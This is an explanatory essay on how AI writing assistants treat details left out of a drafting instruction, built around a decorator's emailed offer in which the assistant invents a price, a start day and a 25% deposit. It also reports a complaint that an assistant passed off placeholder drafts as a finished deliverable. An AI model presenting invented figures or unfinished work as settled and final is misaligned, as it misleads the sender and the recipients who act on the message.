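# Filling in missing dates, amounts and names in AI-drafted correspondence

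## What is missing from a drafted message, and who relies on it

People use AI writing tools to turn short instructions into much of their routine business correspondence, such as offers of work, invoices and emails to arrange meetings. An offer needs a price, an invoice needs an amount and a payment date, and an email about a meeting needs a day and time. The person giving the instruction often leaves some of these out. How the tool handles the missing details matters because someone else may act on the message.

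Take a decorator who works alone and runs her business from an email account. On Saturday 5 December 2026 she types an instruction to an AI assistant: "Write to Dana Reyes, offer to repaint the second-floor offices, start the week after next, and ask for a deposit." A few seconds later she has this:

> Dear Dana,
>
> I would be glad to repaint your second-floor offices. The price for the work is £4,850, and I can start on Monday 14 December. To confirm the booking, please pay a 25% deposit (£1,212.50) in advance.
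>
> Kind regards

The email reads well, and she could send it unchanged. But her instruction contained no price, day of the week or percentage. The decorator is the *sender*, the person or firm who instructs the tool and whose name is on the message. Dana is the *recipient*, who may act on the message's literal wording. A *missing detail* is a date, amount, name, reference or account number that the message needs and the instruction does not state.

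People normally leave things out, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that they often omit whatever seems obvious to them. The price is obvious to the decorator because she worked it out herself. Software makers' own examples also omit details. One of the prompts Microsoft offers for pasting into Outlook's drafting tool is for a follow-up email inviting a webinar audience to "the next session in September", with no day or time. On its help page for Help me write, the equivalent tool in Gmail, Google advises people to make their prompts as specific and detailed as they can.

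The assistant runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. It builds a message one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it calculates how likely each possible next piece is, given the text so far, and picks one to add. After "The price for the work is £", the likely next piece is a digit, even if nobody has supplied a price.

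In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish ambiguous instructions, which allow several reasonable readings, from instructions that omit something the task needs. "Second-floor" could be ambiguous, because in Britain the second floor is two storeys above the ground, and an American tenant might mean the one below it. A careful reader can at least notice the phrase and question it. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that a missing detail leaves no such trace in the request, and that a model can assume a value for it without any sign of having done so.

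### Where the right value lies

The correct value for any detail in the draft may follow from the instruction, be somewhere in the sender's records, be known only to the sender, or still be undecided. The decorator's email has one detail of each kind.

The week of the start date is a *derived value*, one that the tool works out from what the sender gave. Saturday 5 December falls in the week that began on Monday 30 November, so next week begins on 7 December and the week after next on 14 December. Derivations rest on conventions, such as which day starts the week. Because she wrote on a Saturday, calendars that start the week on Sunday or Monday both lead to Monday 14 December. If she had written on Sunday 6 December, a calendar with weeks starting on Monday would still lead to 14 December, but one with weeks starting on Sunday would lead to Monday 21 December.

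*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* defines a quantity as known if it has the same value in every state of affairs consistent with the information so far. If its value differs between them, the problem is underspecified. In every state of affairs consistent with the decorator's instruction, the work starts in the week of 14 December, but in some it starts on the Monday and in others on the Thursday. The instruction therefore settles the week but not the day, so "Monday" is an addition.

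Suppose she had emailed Dana a quotation for the same rooms in October. A tool with access to her mailbox could find it and copy the price into the draft. The price would then be a *retrieved value*, one that comes from the sender's own earlier emails, calendar, price list or similar. Commercial tools already do this. In *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026), Google announced that the feature can connect to Gmail and Google Drive and automatically insert relevant information from them into a draft, such as flight times, soccer schedules and hotel booking codes. A retrieved value can still be wrong, since the October price may have covered fewer rooms or cheaper paint, but the sender can open the source document and check. In the running example, the assistant opened no documents, and £4,850 matches nothing in her files.

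Only the decorator knows the start day. Perhaps another job will keep her busy until the Tuesday and she never put it in a calendar, so no search will find it. In *EA-Bench* (Wan, Xu and Zhao, 2026), a set of test tasks for AI assistants, the assistant can find some facts in the files, while a simulated user holds others and reveals them only when asked. *EA-Bench* separately scores credit based on information the assistant actually obtained and credit it earned on an unsupported assumption.

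Their scoring allows for invented values that happen to be correct. An *invented value* is a plausible value with no support in the instruction, the email thread or the records. The decorator may well have meant Monday, in which case the date in the draft is correct but still invented, because none of those sources supports it.

The decorator wrote "ask for a deposit" without having settled on a figure, so no correct value exists yet for anyone to guess. To settle on one, she would need to consider what the paint costs, how far she trusts Dana's firm to pay, and what the firm will accept. She can check a guessed price against the October quotation and a guessed day against her plans for the week, but she has nothing to check 25% against. The tool has in effect made a business decision in her name, and if she sends the email without considering the figure, the decision becomes hers after the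 fact. A run of earlier invoices with 25% deposits would be decent evidence of what she is likely to choose, but it wouldn't show that she had chosen it for this job. She might want half the money up front from a client she barely knows.

The test problems in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* leave this situation out, because each is designed so that some set of facts would settle the answer. The authors acknowledge that in practice available evidence cannot fill some gaps. A deposit that nobody has chosen is one such gap, and asking the decorator about it prompts her to choose the amount.

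That leaves the £1,212.50. It is the most precise figure in the email and also the one with the least behind it:

0.25 × £4,850 = £1,212.50

The arithmetic is right, but both numbers that went into it are invented, so the result has no more support than they have. The calculation also shows how many facts the email lacks. The same paper measures underspecification by a number *k*, the size of the smallest set of facts that would settle the answer, whatever those facts are. If the answer here is the finished email, *k* is 3: the price, the day and the percentage. Once the decorator supplies those, the amount in pounds and pence can be calculated.

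The draft to Dana is missing more details under a stricter view of what an offer needs. Citizens Advice's *Before you get work done on your home*, a guide for homeowners in England, lists what a trader's quote should include, such as whether the price includes VAT, how long it is valid for and when it can rise. The draft covers none of these, but it doesn't look incomplete because the omissions leave no blanks in the text.

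### What the recipient does next

Dana has an ordinary email in front of her. What she does about it depends on what kind of message it is.

*An Empirical Investigation of Proposals in Collaborative Dialogues* distinguishes a plain commitment, which does not depend on the hearer's agreement, from an offer, in which the speaker indicates a willingness to commit if the hearer accepts. The email is an offer, so the last step is Dana's acceptance, which can be very short. "Yes, go ahead" accepts every figure in the email at once, including those that nobody chose, and Citizens Advice tells homeowners that saying yes to a quote makes a binding agreement.

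British government guidance in *Invoicing and taking payment from customers* requires an invoice to include how much the customer must pay and when. mygov.scot's *Invoicing and payment terms* has a longer list, which includes a unique identification number, the names and addresses of both companies, the date of supply, the date of the invoice and any VAT. Someone in an accounts department reads the amount and the account number and sends the money without negotiating.

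A scheduling email requires less of the recipient, who only has to keep the time free. *MAILEX* (2023), which sorts work emails by what the sender is doing with them, treats the date and place of a meeting as information one person delivers to another. The recipient can act on that information without replying. Dana might turn down another appointment or tell her staff to work from home that day. If the date is wrong, the sender may not find out until someone comes on the wrong day or misses the meeting.

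Dana may act on the decorator's email by agreeing to the price, transferring £1,212.50 and having the second floor cleared for the morning of the 14th.

Dana cannot tell from the text which parts to doubt. The phrase "Monday 14 December" combines a derived week with an invented day. She never saw the decorator's instruction, so she doesn't know that it contained no price. Help me write has a Sources button that lists the emails and documents behind a draft, but Google provides it to the person drafting, and Dana gets only the finished email. The decorator can trace each specific in the draft to the words or the record that support it, a procedure called a *provenance check* here. She would find support for Dana's name and the week of 14 December, but not for the price, the day, the percentage or the deposit sum.

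Dana can check the date and the deposit herself, but both will seem right. 14 December 2026 is a Monday, and a quarter of £4,850 is £1,212.50. The rate also looks like normal trade practice, since 25% is the most that Citizens Advice tells homeowners to agree to, and an office manager could easily have the same figure in mind. If Dana kept the October quotation, she could compare the prices and might catch a discrepancy, but she has no document to check the day or the deposit against. She will reasonably take them for the decorator's own choices, as she would in an email the decorator had typed herself.

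### Three ways to handle the gap

The tool can fill the gap with a likely value, as it did for the decorator, so that the message is ready to send. It can leave a *placeholder*, a visible mark such as [deposit amount], to show that somebody still has to supply a value. Or it can reply with a *clarifying question*, such as "What price, which day and how much deposit?", and write the email once the sender has answered.

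Models sometimes insert placeholders because the tool's developer wrote a standing instruction to do so. *HalluDetect* (2025), a paper on invented facts in legal chatbots, reproduces one such instruction. In legal notices and complaints, the model must use only details from the material supplied to it and insert a placeholder such as [Address] for anything else.

An AI system can also fill in missing information and state its assumptions. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, a comparison of how AI systems carry out everyday tasks, distinguish this from filling in the information without asking the user or stating anything. With an email, a stated assumption would normally go in a note beside the draft, such as "I assumed a 25% deposit". The decorator would see the note but Dana would not, so to Dana the message would look just as finished as it would without the note. A system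 can also combine several treatments in one draft. For example, it could copy the price from the October quotation, ask the decorator about the day, and put [deposit amount] where the figure would go.

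## The case for filling the gap with a likely value

The decorator wanted an email she could send to Dana, and a tool that fills every gap gives her one within seconds. The tool often doesn't have to guess, because many of the details she left out follow from her instruction or are in her files. She reads the email before sending it, so a wrong guess should take her only a few keystrokes to correct, which is usually less work than finishing a half-written message.

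Google has built its Gmail drafting tool around this order of work. Its *June Workspace Drops* (2026), a monthly product announcement, tells people to prompt for a first draft as they normally would. If the draft lacks a detail or a deadline, they type another instruction and Gmail updates the text. The sender doesn't have to work out in advance what the message needs, and a specific figure gives her something to react to. The decorator might have no answer ready to "How much deposit?" but know as soon as she sees 25% that she would settle for less.

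Whether this saves time depends on how long she takes to check a value and how often the tool gets it right. Suppose she needs 5 seconds to check a value that is already in the email and 15 seconds to type in a new one. Completing three blanks takes her 45 seconds. Checking three filled values takes 15 seconds, plus another 15 for each one she replaces, so the filled draft is faster if one value is wrong, level if two are wrong and slower if all three are. With *n* values, *w* of them wrong, a checking time *c* and a typing time *t*, the filled draft is faster when

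*nc* + *wt* < *nt*, or *w*/*n* < 1 − *c*/*t*

The timings are only illustrative, but the formula shows where the argument is weak. The decorator can check a start day from memory, but if she has to open an old quotation to check a price, *c* is close to *t* and the advantage disappears. The formula also assumes that she checks every value, which senders may not do.

Corrections can introduce errors too. Suppose the price she had in mind was £5,200. If she replaces only the £4,850, the deposit in the email stays at £1,212.50, which is about 23% of the new price instead of the stated 25%. She is safer asking the tool to change the price, since it can then recalculate the deposit.

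Some evidence on drafting speed comes from DNV, a company that certifies ships. Its technical help desk answers about 60,000 questions a year about ships in service and guarantees a reply within 24 hours. Bach, Babic and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLM-Generated Draft Replies to Support Human Experts*, studied a trial in which a language model drafted replies for the desk's engineers to edit and send. They found that the drafts could improve efficiency and time management but frequently needed manual changes to make them accurate and relevant. The final replies resembled the drafts only moderately. The researchers used observation, interviews, a survey and a comparison of texts, so the study is better evidence of how the engineers regarded the drafts than of how much time they saved. The trial also ran on GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, so its correction rate is probably a poor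 guide to current tools. Whatever the model, though, a draft can be useful without being fully accurate if the person editing it knows the subject, as the decorator knows her own prices.

### A complaint about placeholders

Some users object strongly when a tool returns something unfinished. *When “Generate the Final Deliverable” Produces Placeholder Output Instead* is a complaint from the OpenAI Developer Community, dated 3 June 2026 and reposted by another site. The user reports giving an assistant an existing proposal and a company logo and asking for a 15-page document ready to send to a client. According to the complaint, the assistant repeatedly presented outlines, text dumps and "placeholder PDFs" as the final document, and kept returning to the photographs and brand guidelines it lacked. The user argued that "explanation should not replace execution".

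A single complaint can't show how common the problem is, and this one supports filling gaps less than it first appears to. The user wanted the strongest version the assistant could produce from the available material, with clearly marked placeholders where further assets would improve it, and mainly objected to the assistant calling a draft final. The user had also asked for "updated pricing", but the materials listed in the complaint include no new prices. If the assistant had made some up, the proposal would have looked more finished, but the user could have sent a client prices that nobody had set.

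### How tools fill gaps from the sender's records

The argument is much stronger when the tool looks up the value. Google says that since May 2026, Help me write has searched Gmail and Drive by default for prompts that have relevant context, so the decorator doesn't need to tell it to search. The first common use Google lists is replying to inquiries from customers and partners, who may well act on a price or date in the reply. *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (2026), which Google published in September, describes an extension of this approach beyond email. Google's Gemini assistant can now work across the company's office apps from a single prompt in Gmail, Chat, Drive, Docs or Slides. Previously, people had to prompt it within each app.

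In a booklet on Workspace Intelligence, the search system behind these features, Google describes four stages. The system first works out which folders to check and which people might have the answer. It then searches email, calendar, files and meeting notes together. If it doesn't find enough, it looks for more, such as recent updates from the person leading a project. Finally, it strips things like messy email chains and extra links from the results. It can only look at files the user already has permission to open.

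For the decorator's instruction, such a system would probably search her correspondence with Dana and find the October quotation. It might also check old invoices for her usual deposit and her calendar for the week of 14 December. The model would then write the email using these results, and if the search had found the right quotation, the price would be a retrieved value.

Her instruction doesn't contain the word "quotation", so a search for matching words might miss the document. Google's system searches by meaning instead. In the booklet's example, a search for "financial projections" also finds a file called "Q3 Revenue Estimates".

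Bach and colleagues explain how DNV's version of such a search works. The system converts each of 600,000 past cases into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. When a new inquiry arrives, the system converts that too and compares it with the stored cases using cosine similarity:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Here **a** and **b** are the two lists of numbers. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, and lower the further apart they point. The system picks the three past inquiries with the highest scores, and the language model drafts its answer from those inquiries, DNV's replies to them, and the new inquiry. DNV's engineers also get links to similar past cases that informed the draft, so they can check where a statement came from.

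### When the search finds the wrong record

A high similarity score means that two texts are about similar things, not that a price in one of them still holds. Suppose the October quotation was for £4,600, and in November Dana rang to ask for a harder-wearing paint that adds £600. The decorator remembers the call, so she has £5,200 in mind, but she never wrote the change down. The tool finds the quotation and puts £4,600 in the draft.

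This error is harder to catch than an invented price. A provenance check that flagged £4,850 would still pass £4,600, because that figure comes from a real quotation she wrote to the right person. The check shows only that a value has a source, so she still has to find out whether the source is up to date.

The file format can also lead a search to an old price. DNV's system didn't read attachments such as PDFs, and tradespeople often send their quotations that way. A tool with the same limitation would find the October email with the words "quotation attached" but not the price in the attachment. It might then use a price from the body of an older email.

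The tool may also use the wrong thread. Google's system considers which documents the user has looked at recently, which is sensible when she is still on the same task. But if the decorator spent Saturday morning on a quotation for a dental practice, the 30% deposit from that quotation could end up in Dana's email. Both documents concern repainting commercial rooms, so their embeddings would be close too. If Dana had changed the paint by email and the new price appeared only in a long chain of replies, a tidying stage that strips out messy chains could lose the correction.

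Names cause a different sort of error. Perhaps the decorator once painted a house for another Dana Reyes and exchanged dozens of emails with her. Google's system considers whom the user works with and on which projects, which should usually point to the right person. But a new client has sent few emails, so the other Dana's could easily dominate the results. The draft might then quote the rate the decorator gave the other Dana two years ago, or disclose her address to the new client. An invented value could hardly cause the second error, because that requires a real customer's details.

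The booklet gives no figure for how often the system retrieves the wrong document. Google warns on its help page for Help me write that Gemini features may suggest inaccurate information, and advises people to mention a specific email or file to ensure accuracy. If the decorator wrote "use the price in the quotation I sent Dana in October", the system would probably rule out the dental practice and the other Dana. The price would still be £600 too low, and the system would be less convenient because she would have to remember which document to name.

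### What OpenAI and Anthropic expect of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and both acknowledge that the models don't always behave that way. Neither company gives unqualified support to filling in missing details.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec covers instructions that leave things out, especially when the model is working on a task with some independence. In those settings OpenAI expects the model to "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". This favours the complete draft when the email hasn't been sent. So does the principle that a model acting for a user should prefer reversible approaches, which OpenAI added to the Spec in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The decorator can easily change a figure in a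 draft, but she would find it much harder to withdraw one that Dana has accepted.

But the Spec also makes truthfulness a default that only an explicit instruction can override, and "ask for a deposit" doesn't instruct the model to make up a percentage. A defender of filling could reply that the draft is only a suggestion to the decorator, who hasn't told Dana anything until she sends it. That seems right if the decorator knows which figures are suggestions. If the draft gives £4,850 without comment, she may reasonably think the price has a real basis. OpenAI also observes that a model rarely knows how someone will use its output or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. The model therefore often can't tell whether anyone will review the draft, which the case for filling depends on.

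OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in a passage on the risk of misunderstanding a task, tells the model to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. The commentary *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the headings of a 2025 edition. That heading is a guideline, a default that context can adjust without an explicit instruction, while "Do not lie" has a firmer status. A sender who plainly wants clean text might therefore get fewer notes and questions, but that preference wouldn't justify a falsehood.

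OpenAI revised the Spec again on 18 August 2026. The release notes list clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises and a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". None of the changes they describe concerns missing details, though they also mention a few other small edits.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour intended for its Claude models, relies more on judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to be helpful, but not in a "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way". An email that leaves every uncertain detail in brackets for the sender to fill in could fit that description. Yet Anthropic also says that helpfulness is more than "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user" and should give appropriate weight to the different people with a stake in the interaction, who arguably include Dana. Anthropic's ethical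 requirements, which include high standards of honesty, generally come before helpfulness when the two conflict.

Anthropic prefers judgement to fixed rules because rules often fail to anticipate situations, but it accepts that clear rules make sense when mistakes would be serious enough. For correspondence, this suggests a model could reasonably propose half an hour for an informal meeting but should never make up a bank account number. A deposit percentage falls between the two. The model might infer it from past invoices, but the decorator should at least know that it did.

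### Listing the assumptions beside the draft

The tool could fill the gaps and tell the decorator what it assumed. She would get the same email to Dana, with a short note next to it:

> Please check the price, start day and deposit before sending. You didn't give a price, and I haven't searched your files, so I put £4,850. You gave only the week for the start, so I put Monday. You didn't give a deposit figure, so I put 25%, which is £1,212.50 at this price.

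This is the best version of the case for filling. The decorator still has a complete email, and she no longer has to work out which parts the tool supplied. The week of 14 December isn't on the list because it follows from what she wrote. She can answer all three points in one line by typing "£5,200, Wednesday, 20%". The tool then changes the date to Wednesday 16 December and recalculates the deposit:

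0.20 × £5,200 = £1,040

If she is happy with a value, she leaves it alone.

The note can also make an outdated value easier to spot if it puts the source and date beside each retrieved figure, at least for a sender who remembers what has changed since. If it read "Price: £4,600, from your quotation of 12 October", the date might well remind her of Dana's call about the paint. Help me write already lets her open a list of sources, but she has to think to look.

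The note has to be short, though. The tool also assumed that the price was in pounds, that "Dana" was a suitable greeting and that the offer needed no expiry date. A note listing every such assumption would be longer than the email, and the decorator would soon stop reading them. A sensible limit is to list only the values that Dana might act on. Even then, the note may be incomplete, because the model can list only the assumptions it has identified.

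The main objection is that the note stays with the decorator while the figure goes to Dana, so the note protects Dana only if the decorator reads it. The decorator might also copy the email out of a chat window and accidentally leave the note behind, or a colleague might open the saved draft the next morning and send it without seeing the note.

The reply is that the decorator is the one who can act on the note. Dana doesn't know what deposit the decorator wants, so telling her that a tool assumed 25% would only prompt her to write back and ask. Once the decorator has read that her instruction gave no figure and decided to keep 25%, the figure is her choice, and Dana is right to rely on it wherever it came from. People who dictate letters have long worked with assistants this way, and nobody expects the assistant's queries to go out with the letter.

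Sometimes the uncertainty can go into the email. If the email reads "I expect to start on Monday 14 December and will confirm the day by Wednesday", Dana knows not to clear the floor yet. That wording works for a date or an estimated price, but not for a request for payment, because Dana can't transfer a provisional amount.

The reply is convincing when the decorator reads the note, but it doesn't address cases where the email is copied or a colleague sends the saved draft. For the saved draft, a tool could disable the send button until someone confirms each assumption, as a send check does for an unfilled placeholder. But someone would have to approve three values before sending the email, which would take nearly as long as answering three questions.

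## The case for a visible placeholder

If somebody has to approve three values before the email can go out, the tool could put placeholders in their place. The decorator would still get the greeting, the offer, the week of 14 December and the request for a deposit. The price would appear as [total price], which she can't mistake for a real figure. The draft would be nearly as useful as a finished one, and it would show her which facts the tool didn't have.

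The placeholder also stays in the text, so it can't get lost the way a separate note about assumptions can. It leaves her to choose the deposit, whereas a 25% already filled in may sway her towards that figure.

The tool should still fill in details it can easily work out, such as Dana's name and the week of 14 December. If it put brackets around those, the complaint about "placeholder PDFs" would be fair.

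### Names and numbers in Google's earlier email tools

*LaMPost* (Goodman, Buehler and colleagues, 2022) describes an email editor for adults with dyslexia, built by researchers at Google and the University of Washington. The researchers tried to make a language model expand a bulleted outline into a full email by giving it a few worked examples to imitate, which is called few-shot prompting. Each example paired an outline of three to seven points with an email that put the points into sentences and added no new information. The model still made up people's names when the outline gave none, and it copied in unrelated details from the prompt.

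The researchers then rewrote the example emails to follow the outlines more closely, and the model began returning the outline word for word. That stopped the inventions, but a tool that only repeats the outline has little value, so they dropped the feature. For future work, they suggested replacing anything in the example emails that wasn't in the outlines with blanks, though they reported no test of the idea. They expected the model to leave blanks too and thought users might be comfortable filling in the details themselves.

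Invented details also appeared in a feature that stayed in the editor, which reworded passages the user selected. One of the 19 people who tried the editor noticed that a suggested rewording mentioned a "nice patio", although his email didn't mention one. He removed the suggestion but wondered whether he would catch the next mistake.

Google's older tools had less opportunity to invent things. Smart Reply offered three short replies to an incoming email, all from a fixed collection. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) explain in *Smart Reply* that they built the collection from sentences that occurred often across many users' emails, and that human raters checked how the software had grouped them by meaning. Before training the model, they removed greetings such as "Hi John" and replaced personal names, phone numbers, email addresses and uncommon words with special tokens, a sort of placeholder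 used only in the training data. An uncommon figure like £4,850 was therefore very unlikely to appear in a suggested reply.

Smart Reply could still propose a day. In one example, Alice writes that she is free on Tuesday and Wednesday, and the model's most likely replies include "I can do Tuesday", "I can do Wednesday" and "I can do either". The model worked only from the incoming message, so each reply is a guess about the user's plans. But the user had to tap a reply to choose it, and would almost certainly see the day when doing so.

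Smart Compose completes a sentence while the user is typing it. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gmail Smart Compose*, replaced names and phone numbers in the training data in the same way, and showed a suggestion only when the model was confident enough. They measured confidence by the logarithm of the probability that the model gave the suggested words, adjusted for length. In its simplest form, for a suggestion of *m* words:

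score = (1/*m*) log P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₘ | context)

The context includes the subject line, the previous email and whatever the user has typed so far. If the subject is "Thursday", the other person has written "Thursday is great!" and the user types "I will work on T", the tool offers to complete "Thursday". If the model gives that word a probability of 0.95, the score is log 0.95, or about −0.05. If the thread mentioned no day and the model gave Tuesday and Thursday a probability of 0.5 each, the score would be log 0.5, or about −0.69. With a threshold between these two scores, the tool would show nothing in the second case, and the user would type the day.

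A high score means only that the words are likely. When a user wrote about meeting an investor, Google's model suggested "Did you want to meet him", and when the user wrote about a nurse, it suggested "her", although it had no information about either person. Google responded by removing every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun, so users had to type the pronoun themselves.

Both tools could leave missing details to the user because she was already writing the email. A tool that writes the whole email from a short instruction can't stop at "The price for the work is £" and wait for her to carry on. Current models also write names and numbers freely, with no vetted collection of sentences to limit them. A placeholder lets such a tool leave out one value and still write the rest of the email.

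*Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) goes much further. Its prompt instructs a model to write German hospital discharge letters using placeholders from a fixed catalogue instead of any real name, date, address or number. Separate software then inserts the values. Because German titles change with grammar ("Herr Weber" as the subject of a sentence, "Herrn Weber" as its object), each placeholder for a person also records the grammatical case. The decorator's assistant could likewise draft the text and leave the facts to separate software, with the decorator supplying whatever the software couldn't find.

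### What makes a placeholder easy to fill

Some placeholders have no label. Many hospitals keep patient records in software from Epic, whose text templates mark a gap with three asterisks, known as a wildcard. In its guide to the software, Mercy Health explains that users can type over the asterisks or delete them. That works if the rest of the sentence makes the missing value obvious. In "Please pay a deposit of ***", the value isn't obvious, because the decorator could enter a percentage or an amount in pounds. A label such as [deposit, % of price] shows that a percentage is needed, so a colleague could fill it in without having seen her instruction.

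Labels matter even more when software fills in the placeholders. Mailbutler, an add-on for Apple Mail, Gmail and Outlook, fills them with details from the user's contacts. According to Mailbutler's *How do I use Placeholders?*, a placeholder named "company" works only if the field in the contacts tool is also named "company" and not, say, "business".

The tool should also avoid making the user enter the same fact twice. A separate bracket for the deposit in pounds would let the decorator enter an amount that does not match the percentage, so the tool should calculate the amount or leave it out.

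A placeholder must not look like real data. People often use stand-ins such as "John Smith" or £100 while drafting, and someone may later take them for fact. In the email to Dana, a stand-in price of £5,000 would look exactly like an invented one. Words in brackets avoid this problem. So does the word EMPTY in red with a dashed red underline, which CPSI's *Insert a Phrase* describes in another hospital records system.

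An unmarked blank is risky in a different way. *A retrospective analysis of discharge summaries from a tertiary care hospital* found that 62% of summaries from a cancer unit included the section on medicines the patient had stopped taking. In the other 38%, a reader would struggle to tell whether the patient had stopped nothing or the doctor had forgotten to say. The study recommends writing "N/A" or "nil" instead. Blanks are even harder to spot in an email, because a sentence like "Please pay a deposit in advance" reads perfectly well without an amount.

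Colour helps the sender find a gap, but it can disappear when she pastes the email as plain text, so the mark should be clear without colour. Colour can also mark text that software will replace with a value. Corti's *smartphrase tokens*, a guide to using the company's AI note-writing software with Epic, describes AI-written notes that can contain the literal text ".vitals". The clinician sees this text in blue and clicks Refresh, and if the hospital's setup allows it, Epic replaces the text with the patient's measurements from that visit.

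Epic also lets staff press F2 to move through the gaps. A University of Kentucky (2023) guide tells them to insert a template and then use the key to complete its wildcards and lists of options. The templates work in letters as well as notes.

A jump key changes the earlier comparison of filled drafts and placeholders, in which the two were equally fast if two of the three filled values were wrong. Suppose the key cuts the time to type a value from 15 seconds to 10 in both drafts. Completing three placeholders now takes 30 seconds. Checking three filled values at 5 seconds each and replacing two takes

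3 × 5 + 2 × 10 = 35 seconds

The filled draft is now faster only if at most one value is wrong. Part of a filled draft's advantage therefore comes from placeholders being awkward to complete.

The sender may also want a list of the details still to be filled in. Mailbutler's sidebar shows whether the details for the placeholders are complete or missing, and previews what the tool will insert. The decorator hardly needs a list for a three-sentence email, but she might want one for a 15-page proposal. The preview could be useful even in a short email, because she might notice that the tool was about to insert the other Dana's address.

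### Who or what should fill each gap

Gong sells software that sales teams use to write and send email. Its *Placeholders FAQs* describes two kinds of placeholder. Field placeholders appear in purple and should fill automatically, while manual placeholders appear between curly brackets for the sender to replace. This formatting lets the sender see which gaps need her attention.

The company uses a third form for passages that AI writes. Gong's *Add AI-generated content with inline prompts* explains that the person preparing a template types an instruction between double square brackets, and the software replaces it with text based on past calls, emails and sometimes the web. One example email takes the customer's name and company from fields and has the AI write two bullet points about the customer's priorities. The rest of the wording is fixed, so the person preparing the template decides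 in advance which parts the AI may write. They could still ask it for a price, and Gong warns users to review what the AI generates.

If Gong has too few calls or emails with a customer, it may fail to generate the AI passage. The email then doesn't send, and the user sees an error. In the decorator's email, by contrast, the AI had no record to work from and still filled in a price of £4,850.

In her email, this arrangement would fill in Dana's name automatically, take the price from the latest quotation if there was one, and leave the deposit amount for her to enter. The model would write the surrounding sentences.

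### Marks for the decorator and wording for Dana

With placeholders, the draft would look like this:

> Dear Dana,
>
> I would be glad to repaint your second-floor offices. The price for the work is [total price, £], and I can start on [day] in the week of Monday 14 December. To confirm the booking, please pay a deposit of [deposit, % of price] in advance.
>
> Kind regards

The brackets are for the decorator, and Dana should never see them. They suit details that she knows or can decide on the spot. Sometimes, though, the sender doesn't have the answer either, and then the uncertainty belongs in the email itself. Suppose the decorator has told the tool that the job will cost about £5,200, depending on the price of the harder-wearing paint, and that she will settle everything by Wednesday:

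> Dear Dana,
>
> I would be glad to repaint your second-floor offices. My estimate for the work is £5,200. I have provisionally set aside the week of Monday 14 December for you, with the start day to be confirmed. I will send you the final price, the start day and the amount of the deposit by Wednesday 9 December.
>
> Kind regards

Each qualification gives Dana different information. "Estimate" means that the price may change, whereas tradespeople normally use "quotation" for a fixed price. "Provisionally" means that the decorator is holding the week but could still move the job, so Dana should only pencil it in. "To be confirmed" means that the decorator hasn't given a day. Dana can't tell from that phrase alone how long to wait, so the email also needs the date in its last sentence.

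The tool could easily invent that date too. If the decorator hadn't mentioned Wednesday, including it would commit her to a date she never gave. The draft should then say "by [date]", so she can fill it in before sending the message to Dana.

Calling an invented price an estimate doesn't make it honest, because an estimate needs some basis. "My estimate is £4,850" would tell Dana that the decorator had estimated the job, when she hadn't. The £4,600 in the October quotation does have a basis, so the tool could write "£4,600 [October quotation, still correct?]" and let the decorator confirm the figure, change it or call it an estimate. Calling it an estimate would change the offer, because Dana couldn't hold the decorator to it as she could to a fixed price.

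Software has to tell these two kinds of mark apart. If it blocked every email containing "to be confirmed", it would stop the second version above, which is ready to send. But if it deletes the sender's marks without requiring an answer, the recipient may get an unmarked gap. McLaren's *To Complete a Signature Deficiency with Visual Cues*, a guide for doctors, describes a system that deletes marks this way. Cues visible only to the doctor or the doctor's group show where a document may need more text. The doctor must review each page with a cue but can sign without adding anything, and the system then deletes the cues. That is sensible if the text was already complete, but if it wasn't, other readers see no sign that anything is missing.

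### When a placeholder goes out unfilled

People sometimes leave gaps in templates unfilled. If the decorator sent her draft without finishing it, Dana would read "please pay a deposit of [deposit, % of price] in advance". Dana might think the decorator careless, or guess that software had written the email, and she couldn't pay until she had a figure.

Hospital records offer some evidence. *Utilization and efficacy of DotPhrases in the electronic medical record* describes a review of notes about patients' wishes for their future care. The template had fields for electronic signatures, but most stayed blank, which the paper attributes to too little training for the junior doctors. Without the proper signatures, the documents weren't legally acceptable. The study of discharge summaries found a procedures section in only 17% of them, but this overstates the problem because many patients had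 no procedure and some doctors recorded one elsewhere in the summary.

These are medical documents and no language model left the gaps, so we can't tell from them how often senders would miss a bracket in a three-sentence email. Senders would probably miss it less often, because [deposit, % of price] in the middle of a sentence stands out more than an empty signature line does. Still, the doctors were trained in medicine but not enough in using the template, and a decorator trying a new email tool is in much the same position.

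Defenders of placeholders can reasonably reply that Dana can see the mistake. If she receives a bracket, she writes back to ask for the figure, but she has no reason to question an invented 25% deposit and may pay it. With the bracket, the decorator loses some time and perhaps some of Dana's good opinion, but nobody has agreed to a deposit the decorator didn't choose. The delay would matter more on an invoice, where a missing account number could hold up the payment.

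Software can also catch a leftover placeholder before a message is sent. Gong warns the sender if an email still contains text between curly brackets or an empty automatic field, and it turns an automated email with an empty field into one for a person to send. Some medical systems are stricter and block signing. Connect Care's *Documentation SmartTools*, a handbook for the Epic-based records system used in Alberta, explains that users can't sign a new note until they have deleted every comment in curly brackets. When someone tries to sign in CPSI's software, it draws a red box around the word EMPTY and requires an answer before they can sign. DocNow's *Signing Notes* covers a separate product that also marks a gap with three asterisks, which it treats as a required field. The Sign button doesn't work until the user has completed it.

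A check of this kind mainly guards against forgetfulness. A block like DocNow's would stop the decorator from accidentally sending Dana the placeholder [deposit, % of price]. She could still click through a warning, but only on purpose.

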